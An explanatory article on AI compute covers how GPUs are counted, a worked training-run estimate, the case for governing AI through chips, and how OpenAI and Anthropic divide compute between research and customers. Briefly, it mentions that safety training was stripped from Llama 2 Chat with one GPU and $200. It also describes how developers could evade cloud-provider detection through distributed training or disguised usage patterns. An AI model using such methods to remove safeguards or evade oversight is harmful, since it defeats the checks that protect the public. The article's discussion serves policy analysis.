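# Compute and AI governance: how GPUs are allocated inside AI labs and across the industry

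## What compute is and how it is counted

Compute is the processing power used to train, test and run AI systems. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centres. Supply is tight, so AI companies ration their chips between research and paying customers, and among research teams. Some have made public promises about the share that safety work will get. Governments also ration chips, through export limits and subsidised access, and some have written laws that impose duties once computation reaches a given amount. All of this depends on counting compute, and the different ways of counting it can give quite different pictures of the same company.

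### Chips, and why AI needs so many

Engineers first built GPUs to draw computer graphics. Colouring millions of pixels means repeating the same simple calculation, and most of the repetitions are independent of one another, so a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, need the same sort of calculation. A network consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which the chip multiplies with the input and adds up, layer after layer. Training adjusts the parameters little by little until the outputs improve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era, around 2010 to 2012, to researchers' first use of GPUs for this purpose. Below, "GPU" also covers rival AI chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, unless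 the difference matters.

A single arithmetic step of this kind is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the chip most estimates use as a reference, can do about 989 trillion of them a second (989 teraFLOP per second) when each number is stored in 16 bits, or binary digits. One H100 would still take more than 7,000 years to complete the training run worked out below. It also has too little memory, since 400 billion parameters at 16 bits each fill 800 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80. So developers connect thousands of chips into a cluster, divide the model and the data among them, and have the chips exchange results at every step.

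They go to this expense because bigger training runs have tended to produce better models. With more operations, a developer can train a model on more data and give it more parameters, which can capture more of the patterns in that data. The improvement is regular enough that researchers speak of scaling laws. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a nonprofit institute that supplies many of the public figures on compute, the number of operations used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this growth by running more chips in parallel, buying better chips and training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018.

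This tendency has exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, took less pre-training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer. GPT-5 was still the stronger reasoning model. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), had more pre-training data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals. Part of the explanation is that algorithmic efficiency improves over time, so developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. Compute gives a fair first estimate of capability among models of the same age and type, but a much worse one across generations.

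### Five things people mean by "compute"

When someone says that a lab "has more compute", they may mean the chips it owns, the GPU-hours it uses, the operations its chips perform, the money it spends or the electrical power its machines draw.

Ownership is the easiest of these to misread, because the owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud providers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle that own data centres and sell time on them. Google owned around five million H100s' worth of chips at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but it rents out much of that and uses another part for its other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million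 H100s' worth and Google DeepMind about 1.58 million, with error ranges that overlap heavily. OpenAI may therefore have been the largest user among the labs, despite owning very little hardware.

Those figures are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, 1,979 teraFLOP per second. Halving the number of bits in each number doubles the H100's speed, so a FLOP figure means little without its precision. By the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about 0.66 of an H100 and Nvidia's newer GB200 as about 2.5. Useful output can grow faster than specified speed. According to a November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

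A GPU-hour is one GPU used or reserved for one hour. Rental contracts and internal budgets are usually measured in GPU-hours, because nobody else can use a GPU while one team holds it. The unit does not reflect how powerful the chip is. According to leaked figures cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, or 54 to 60 million GPU-hours. The worked example below uses only slightly more GPU-hours on H100s but performs over four times as many operations.

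The total number of operations, in FLOP, measures the work done, regardless of who owned the chips or what they cost. It depends partly on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a job achieves. Chips sit idle when data is late, when other chips are still working, or when engineers are fixing a crash, so the total can't be calculated from a lab's hardware alone.

Spending is the measure of compute that accountants and reporters can most often find, but the amount of computing a dollar buys changes with the market. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, so the same bill could represent twice as much computing at the lowest price as at the highest. According to Epoch AI, GPU-hour prices rose by around 30% in the early months of 2026.

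Power is harder to hide, since a large data centre has visible cooling equipment and needs permits. It is usually reported as IT power, the capacity that the computing hardware needs. Epoch AI reports that cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, and that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity. Converting power into computing capacity also requires knowing which chips the data centre uses. Based on the values in Epoch AI's documentation, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 1,210 H100s. This difference in computing per watt is why OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025 while its power capacity tripled.

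Here are OpenAI and Anthropic under each measure, from Epoch AI's figures and simple arithmetic on them:

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | very few | very few | – |
| Chips used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| H100-hours in a year at that size | about 15 billion | about 10 billion | 68% |
| Cloud spending, 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion | 42% |
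| Power capacity, end of 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW | 74% |
| Operations performed | no public figure | no public figure | unknown |

Depending on the row, Anthropic had less than half of OpenAI's compute or about three-quarters of it. The measures may differ because Anthropic grew late in the year, which would raise its year-end capacity more than its full-year spending. Its Amazon and Google chips may also cost less, or the two companies may keep their accounts differently. The 1.4 GW figure is also somewhat suspect because it comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors about a competitor. Epoch AI derived the chip estimates mainly from the power figures, so they are not independent evidence.

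### What labs use it for

The best-known use of compute is the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across a very large amount of text. Post-training then turns the result into a useful model, and a growing part of this stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

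Researchers run experiments before a final training run. They try out ideas at small scale, generate synthetic training data and train models that are never released. Denain and Wu found that this exploration accounted for most of the research and development spending at all three companies they examined. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it is safe, also need chips. Research compute here means the compute used for experiments, evaluations and training runs.

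Inference means running a trained model. Most people encounter it when a chatbot answers them. Labs also run models for their own staff, and this use is growing quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

Training and inference don't divide neatly. When an engineer has a model write code for the next model, the chips are doing inference, but the purpose is research. The same is true when a model writes synthetic data to train another model. Reinforcement learning mixes the two in a single run, since generating the model's attempts is inference, often at great scale, and only the updates that follow are training in the older sense. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because a model writes one token at a time and the arithmetic units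 spend much of that time waiting for memory. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and much less for reinforcement learning.

When an Oracle executive asked Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data-centre team, how the company divides its chips, he said, "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," The Information reported. He described models that ideally run all the time, sampling and training as they go. This probably doesn't describe every lab's practice, because budgets still separate chips that serve customers from chips that do not. But anyone who counts "training compute", including a legislator setting a threshold, now has to decide which inference to include.

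### The arithmetic of a training run

For pre-training there is a handy rule of thumb:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. For models that activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the rule uses only the active ones.

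The rule also gives the amount of training data when the compute and parameter count are known. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that by six times the parameter count gives about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Now take an invented model, purely as an illustration, with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

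6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer has 100,000 H100s, each with a paper speed of 989 teraFLOP per second, and achieves 40% utilisation. The cluster then performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second:

100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second

Dividing the total by this rate gives 2.43 million seconds, or about 28 days. Running 100,000 chips for that long uses about 67 million GPU-hours, which costs between $100 million and $200 million at Denain and Wu's rental prices. The cluster needs about 145 megawatts, based on the roughly 1,450 watts of IT power per H100 in Epoch AI's documentation.

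The weakest input is utilisation, because 40% is somewhat optimistic. At 20%, the same run takes 56 days and 135 million GPU-hours and costs twice as much, although the operation count doesn't change. The total also excludes reinforcement learning and all earlier experiments, so it is well below the full cost of developing the model.

### How large clusters and training runs are now

The largest known data centre by computing capacity is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI. The record was 100,000 in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) instead puts the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power to Colossus 2's 946. New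 Carlisle initially used Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's recent chips. Worldwide, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Training runs are harder to observe than data centres. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP; the worked example is between four and five times as large. The largest known run is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI's September 2026 summary. A run of that size would occupy the example's 100,000 chips for nearly five months. If all of Colossus 2 worked on a single job at the same precision and utilisation, it could repeat the run in about ten days, and in three months it could pass 4 × 10^27 FLOP. In practice, a site of that size runs many jobs for several users at once, so its capacity sets an upper limit on the size of a run but is a poor guide to the size of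 any actual run.

Public estimates are not enough to determine whether anyone has yet crossed 10^27. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that he expected no pre-training run of that size before 2027, but the hardware for one now exists, so one may already have happened.

Developers rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its power capacity over time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* that even data on which chips developers train with is scarce. If a company gives a parameter count and a dataset size, or a chip count and a duration, outsiders can do the arithmetic above. Otherwise, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on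 average for models with known figures. Even estimates for well-studied runs can be uncertain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to nearly 400 million GPU-hours.

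## Why compute is thought easier to govern than data or algorithms

A government that wants to influence how companies develop AI could regulate the data they train on, the algorithms they use, the people they hire or the chips they run. Many researchers would start with the chips. Tim Hwang was among the first to argue for this, in 2018, and Sastry and colleagues published the first full version of the argument in February 2024.

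Their argument needs compute to be both important and governable. On importance, they point to the growth in training runs. The compute behind notable models rose by a factor of about 350 million in 13 years, much faster than chips improved, because developers kept paying for larger clusters. On governability, they name four properties:

- Detectability: large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so outsiders can find it.
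- Excludability: chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep other people from using them.
- Quantifiability: people can measure, report and verify computing power fairly easily.
- Supply chain concentration: a few firms dominate several key steps in making AI chips.

Most of this comes down to chips being objects. If a researcher copies a dataset, the owner still has it, and a million other people can copy it too. If one lab is using a GPU, nobody else can use it at the same moment. Sastry and colleagues rated compute, the other inputs and the finished model on each property:

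| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled staff | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Data is rated "medium" for excludability, presumably because companies can keep it secret, but algorithms are rated "low" even though frontier labs increasingly keep those secret too. Secrecy protects either one only until it is published. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Skilled staff are easier to find than an algorithm, but their skill is very hard to measure, since citation counts vary by field and favour older researchers. Civil liberties also limit how far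 a state may direct skilled staff.

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison were more pessimistic in 2023. They thought AI was much harder to control than nuclear weapons, which are physical and countable, because its main advances happen in people's minds and in laboratories. Sastry and colleagues can accept most of that, because their argument depends only on compute being physical and countable and on frontier developers needing a great deal of it.

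### What a government could do with it

Sastry and colleagues describe three capacities that control over compute would strengthen. One is visibility, the ability to find out who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. For example, a government could require cloud providers to check the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of compute and to report that use, much like the know-your-customer rules for banks. A 2023 US executive order included such a requirement for foreign customers, but the government revoked the order in January 2025.

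Allocation is the ability to steer resources towards chosen people and uses. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives the example of the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US public computing programme. The pilot could supply chips, which academics often struggle to afford at market prices, for work on public health, clean energy or defence against the misuse of AI.

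Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of a rule. A regulator could make large-scale cloud access conditional on an audit, so that a developer who failed to submit the results would lose access to the chips. Sastry and colleagues propose that the regulator set the conditions and the cloud provider apply them, because the provider has a financial incentive to grant access.

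The categories overlap. Withholding chips from a rule-breaker, for example, is both allocation and enforcement. Governments already subsidise compute, but some of the enforcement ideas would need new chips. The 19 authors disagree about which of the measures, if any, would be desirable.

### Finding the clusters

A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs a grid connection and occupies a site that satellites can photograph. Sastry and colleagues calculated that 20,000 H100s, the size of a supercomputer Amazon had recently announced, would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle now has about forty times the power of that 20,000-chip machine. Worldwide, AI chips need over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's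 *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

However, these signs show where a building is but not what runs inside it. Most large data centres hold general-purpose computers rather than AI clusters, and a satellite image may not show the difference.

A developer might also avoid using one large site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how someone could divide a training run into smaller workloads and place them with several cloud providers. The providers would struggle to detect this unless they shared information. Traffic between the sites may not reveal the run either. When INTELLECT-1 was trained over the internet, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

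Milton Mueller goes further, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). He argues that AI is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and thinks frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep scaling.

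*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, and that spreading a training run over small sites becomes steeply more expensive as the run approaches frontier scale. Mueller's objection therefore seems right about AI computing in general but much less damaging to rules about the few largest runs. Sastry and colleagues mainly want governments to watch those runs, although the largest run of one year will look ordinary a few years later.

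### Keeping people off the chips

Control over access to chips is strongest when the user rents them. A cloud provider can close a customer's account, and it can cut off a hacker once it notices the break-in. Since most AI developers rent their chips, a government can control many developers' access through a few cloud companies.

A government can stop further shipments of chips, but it has little control over those already sold. The seller can't easily recall them, and the buyer may resell them to someone the government meant to exclude. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence, but they present the idea as speculative, with security risks of its own.

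Chips become outdated, so a developer that loses access to new ones keeps its old chips but falls behind competitors who can still buy. According to The Decoder, Nvidia's B300 already brings in most of the company's AI revenue, while the H100's share has fallen below a tenth. Cutting off access to new chips therefore helps a government that wants to keep someone away from the frontier, but it does little against a user who is content with older capabilities. A cluster like the one OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4 could still repeat that training run, and with better algorithms it could probably do so in less time.

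Buyers who are denied the best chips may smuggle them, rent them abroad or use larger numbers of weaker ones. Denial also gives a large enough country a reason to build its own chip industry. Sastry and colleagues expected these responses, so they don't treat excludability as permanent.

### Counting operations without knowing their purpose

Compute is easier to measure than the quality of a dataset or the talent of a research team, because chips have published specifications and cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. Outsiders have a harder time measuring it. Epoch AI notes that most chipmakers don't disclose exact sales, so its worldwide totals are estimates, often with significant uncertainty. A regulator could demand better figures, but Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on what companies reported about their own training runs, and that none had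 set up an independent technical check.

Even perfect figures on how much compute a customer uses would not show what it is used for, which is harder to determine. A customer could use the same ten thousand GPU-hours to build a shopping assistant or to design pathogens. The instructions that reach a chip are extremely low-level, so it is hard to infer the purpose from them, and reading the customer's code would expose trade secrets and private data.

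The broad distribution of chips is a poor guide to frontier development. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the world's AI chips were therefore used for something other than building those companies' models.

Cloud providers can learn a little about what a cluster is used for without looking at the code. A cluster that serves models to users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads from local storage. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield mention this as a less invasive source of evidence. The difference will probably shrink as reinforcement learning mixes inference into training, and a customer who wanted to mislead the provider could imitate the other pattern. Counting compute is a reasonable way for a regulator to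 decide which companies to question, but the regulator still has to ask them what they are doing.

### How concentrated the supply chain is

One company designs an advanced AI chip, and another, called a foundry, prints the design onto silicon. The foundry needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short wavelengths of light to draw the finest features. Cloud providers and other large buyers then install the finished chips in data centres.

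When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Three American firms (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated cloud computing outside China. By comparison, each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. New competitors can't appear quickly, since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

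The design stage has since become less concentrated. Nvidia's share of the AI chip market had fallen to about 70% by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Custom chips, which a company designs for its own workloads, were expected to power 27.8% of the AI servers shipped in 2026. Forecasters expected shipments of these chips to grow 44.6% that year, compared with 16.1% for general-purpose GPUs such as Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its custom chips, called TPUs. It also reports that Broadcom, a chip company, planned to sell TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic, so they may spread beyond Google.

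The industry has more chip designers than it had in 2024, which weakens any policy that depends on Nvidia alone. This growth has much less effect on a policy that depends on manufacturing, because the designers mostly use the same foundry, TSMC. TSMC makes the custom chips of all five big technology companies that Tom's Hardware covers.

China is the bigger uncertainty, and the experts Ansari cites disagree about how advanced its chipmaking is. One describes Chinese manufacturing as "generations behind" in areas such as EUV lithography. Another reports that chips made in China are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, says Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away". So far, Chinese chipmaking seems to have affected supply only within China, since Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers and has found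 no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. If Huawei began exporting in volume, buyers that American or Dutch rules now exclude would have another supplier.

Ansari concludes that compute governance can work only for a limited time. Governments could require new controls inside chips only while a few companies make nearly all chips, but the most ambitious controls would take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, the manufacturing advantage has eroded by about 2032. That date is a guess based on several uncertain trends, but it shows why a policy that relies on today's market may come too late.

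### Three hard cases

First, a dangerous biology model could be as small as AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, which is a useful scientific tool. Training AlphaFold 2 took fewer than 10^23 operations, at most about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, 10^23 operations would occupy 100 H100s for about a month and cost between $105,000 and $210,000. The chips would need about 145 kilowatts, too little for anyone to detect by satellite, and a university department could afford to rent them.

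Compute at this scale is not detectable and is barely excludable, because thousands of organisations have legitimate access to 100 GPUs. The operations are still just as easy to count, but the count doesn't distinguish the dangerous model from harmless ones. The 2023 US order tried to deal with this by lowering the reporting threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That works only if the regulator knows what data the developer used, so the rule requires tracking data, which regulating compute was supposed to make unnecessary. The limit could instead be lowered for all models, but Ansari cites work by Puri showing that limits low enough to block attacks from miniature AI systems would also disrupt many academic and business uses.

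Someone might also run a finished model on rented chips without its developer's consent, perhaps using stolen weights (the parameters that training produced). The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 100,000 H100s a month to train, but ten H100s have enough memory to hold its weights at 16 bits per number, and a few more would run it. Removing a model's safety training can take even fewer chips. Researchers did this to Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

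The cloud provider can cut such a customer off completely, but it first has to detect the activity that would justify doing so. Large-scale use may be recognizable from its computing pattern. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that this method works at present capability levels but won't last, because better algorithms reduce the compute that powerful inference needs. A careful user could also keep its usage small or move to another provider.

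Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason to govern development, while the project is still large and the copies don't yet exist. They often compare chips with uranium, but they admit that the comparison fails when model weights are stolen. The thief doesn't need to repeat the training run, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to enrich uranium.

In the third case, a lab promises a share of its own chips to safety research. Judged by the four properties, its managers are ideally placed to govern compute. They know where every chip is, can move it from one team to another, and have records of every GPU-hour. Sastry and colleagues define "policymaker" broadly enough to include decision-makers at AI companies, so this is allocation in their sense.

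An outsider has almost none of these advantages. A data center looks the same and draws the same power whichever team is using it. The concentrated chip supply doesn't help, because the company that made the promise already has the chips and keeps the records of their use. To check the promise, an outsider would need those records and an agreed definition of safety research, because counting GPU-hours doesn't settle which work qualifies. The company can easily state such a promise precisely and keep it, but outsiders have to take the company's word unless it shares its records.

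### Privacy, concentrated power and blunt rules

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield call compute governance "a double-edged sword" and write that "some things are better ungoverned". Much of the longer paper covers the risks. Detailed reports from cloud providers could expose private activities or trade secrets. A government register of frontier training runs would attract spies, and an official who left to join a competitor would bring knowledge of the register's contents.

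The more serious worry is how much power compute governance could give officials. One idea in the paper is a government "compute reserve", which would buy most or all of the leading AI chips and release them at a rate that officials thought safe. Whoever ran it could speed up or slow down a whole field of technology, and could refuse chips to people they disliked. Sastry and colleagues point out that society rarely gives policymakers such power. They also mention corruption, the suppression of dissent and regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. If chips had remote off-switches, hackers might also learn to use them.

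Blunt rules can do harm even when regulators apply them honestly. Refusing someone chips stops their harmless work along with the harmful, before they have done anything wrong. The paper therefore reserves such controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards. It also proposes exempting consumer hardware and small-scale computing. This exemption would cover almost all chips, because data-centre AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of those produced in 2022. Other proposed safeguards would protect private data, give companies access to the courts, and require regulators to review the rules at least once a year.

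Critics think that safeguards of this kind don't address the main problem. Adam Thierer (2023) and Jeremy Howard (2023) object that licences for large-scale AI would raise barriers to competition and centralise power. Thierer adds that digital technology has grown so fast because people mostly didn't need permission to use it. Some object to the concentration itself. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) accepts that the four properties make compute governance powerful, but proposes a training method meant to remove the bottleneck so that networks of smaller groups could build capable models. Ansari also reports resistance from countries that import their chips and would have little say in how the producing countries used a power to disable those chips.

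This criticism has some extra force because five of the original paper's 19 authors gave OpenAI as an affiliation, and a company of that size could benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call suspicion on this point "healthy" and add that the authors don't all endorse every claim.

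These objections are stronger against some measures than others. A duty to report a few very large training runs gives a government little beyond some sensitive information. A compute reserve or a remote off-switch gives it control over other people's work, and the critics have the stronger case against these measures unless someone can show that the danger is extreme and that milder rules have failed.

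Exempting small-scale computing protects universities, start-ups and private individuals, but it also exempts hard cases such as the small biology model. As algorithms improve, exempt hardware will be capable of more, and extending the rules to cover it would bring back the intrusion that the exemption was meant to prevent. Sastry and colleagues would leave most of that hardware alone and propose using the large, governable clusters to build defences, for example in cybersecurity and biosecurity, before the same capabilities become cheap.

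## How a lab divides its GPUs between research and products

Managers at an AI lab can move chips from one team to another, which no regulator can do, but they never have enough for every team. Product teams need GPUs to serve customers, who bring in revenue now. Researchers need GPUs to build the next model, which may earn more later or may fail. Safety research draws on the same supply. OpenAI's executives have described in some detail how they choose between these uses, and Anthropic has published the best figures on how the compute is divided.

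### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI divides its GPUs in three steps, according to a 2025 podcast interview with its president, Greg Brockman, reported by Business Insider. Top executives decide how much compute goes to research and how much to the applied teams, which build and run products such as ChatGPT. The heads of research then divide the research share among projects. A small operations team finds GPUs for new projects as older projects wind down.

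Mark Chen, who was OpenAI's chief research officer at the time, has described ranking about 300 projects to decide which should get compute. Such a ranking requires comparing projects that have little in common, such as a cheaper training method and a long-shot idea for a new kind of model. It doesn't determine how many GPUs each project gets or how many projects get any. Pre-training a flagship model can occupy tens of thousands of GPUs for months, as GPT-4.5 did, and stopping halfway would delay the model. Once such a run has started, the ranking probably matters mostly for the remaining chips.

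When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had been short of compute for many years. He said every team has people whose productivity depends directly on how much compute they get, and that the company's most intense internal conversations are about who gets it.

OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, yet Brockman told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the pain of allocating compute "goes up, not down, over time". He blamed an excess of opportunity, since almost every sound idea in deep learning gives fairly good results with enough engineering and compute. Better models also attract more customers, so successful research increases product demand for compute.

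Somebody senior at OpenAI has to guess how many GPUs research should get, because nobody can say beforehand what its results will be worth. The teams that lose out can always argue that the guess was wrong. OpenAI could in principle let teams bid for GPUs instead, but research teams, unlike product teams, have no sales to base a bid on.

### What labs spend on research and on customers

The earliest useful figures on the split are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion figure is based on OpenAI documents seen by journalists, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for "research compute" and noted that the company was spreading the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the $1 billion. It then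 added the result to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguished the two categories.

The two-year assumption is a guess, but changing it affects the result only slightly. Research and development accounts for 74% of the total in Epoch AI's version. It would be 69% without the doubling and 77% if the period were three years.

Denain and Wu found that most of the $5 billion went on exploration rather than final training runs. The most expensive final run was probably GPT-4.5's. It would have cost about $130 million if all of Epoch AI's low assumptions about chips, days and prices were right, and about $1.2 billion if all the high ones were. In a later comparison, Epoch AI estimated that final runs made up about 12% of research and development compute at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its video models. Epoch AI described this as close to OpenAI's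 ratio.

These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot. Serving OpenAI's models that year therefore cost more than $1.8 billion in total, though OpenAI didn't pay all of it.

Much better evidence came in 2026, when Anthropic filed a prospectus to list its shares. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That was about three times the 2024 figure and more than half of its operating expenses. Before the filing, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate a total of $6.8 billion, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. It calculated the inference figure by applying a reported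 profit margin of 40% to projected revenue. The total was only about 7% too low, which suggests that careful outside estimates of a lab's whole compute bill can be fairly good, although the split between research and development and inference is harder to check.

Anthropic's accounts have three main cost lines, and compute appears in all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) explains what each one covers:

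- Cost of revenue is the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for paying customers.
- Research and development is mostly compute for training and for research into new models, but it also includes Anthropic's own use of Claude.
- Sales and marketing includes the fees that Anthropic pays to resellers and cloud platforms.

From these lines, Tom's Hardware estimated how much compute each use received. The table sets its results beside Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

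| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | $6.8 billion | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.8 billion (26%) | at most $1.02 billion (44%) | at most $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access | not separate | at most $0.12 billion (5%) | at most $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Research, training and internal use | $5 billion (74%) | at least $1.20 billion (51%) | at least $5.93 billion (66%) |

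The Anthropic figures are limits, presumably because cost of revenue includes expenses other than compute. Interim figures in a prospectus are usually unaudited, unlike the annual ones. Even so, research and internal use clearly received most of Anthropic's compute in early 2026, as research did at OpenAI two years earlier.

Calling all of the $5.93 billion "research" is a little generous. Anthropic counts internal use of its models as research and development, which seems to include an employee using Claude to draft a contract. Staff at AI labs now use models a great deal, so internal use could be a sizeable part of the total, but the accounts don't list it separately.

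Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to the filing, and the accounts don't describe separate sets of machines for research and products. The company doesn't disclose how it decides the split. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that it assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive, but this leaves open how it decides what counts as productive, which is the difficult part.

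OpenAI's figures for 2025 are less informative about the split. The journalist Ed Zitron made public an audited statement, which the Financial Times verified but OpenAI has not filed publicly. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the headline numbers as $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. That suggests the size of OpenAI's compute bill, but some of the money may have paid for other things, and the headline numbers don't separate research from serving. OpenAI has also filed confidentially to go public, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it won't list in 2026.

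### What a GPU costs a research team

A lab has usually committed to paying for its GPUs before its teams argue over who gets them. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its largest contracts require a minimum payment regardless of how much it uses. Giving a research team another thousand GPUs from the existing stock therefore adds almost nothing to the company's bill. The lab instead gives up the value of the best other use of those GPUs, which economists call the opportunity cost.

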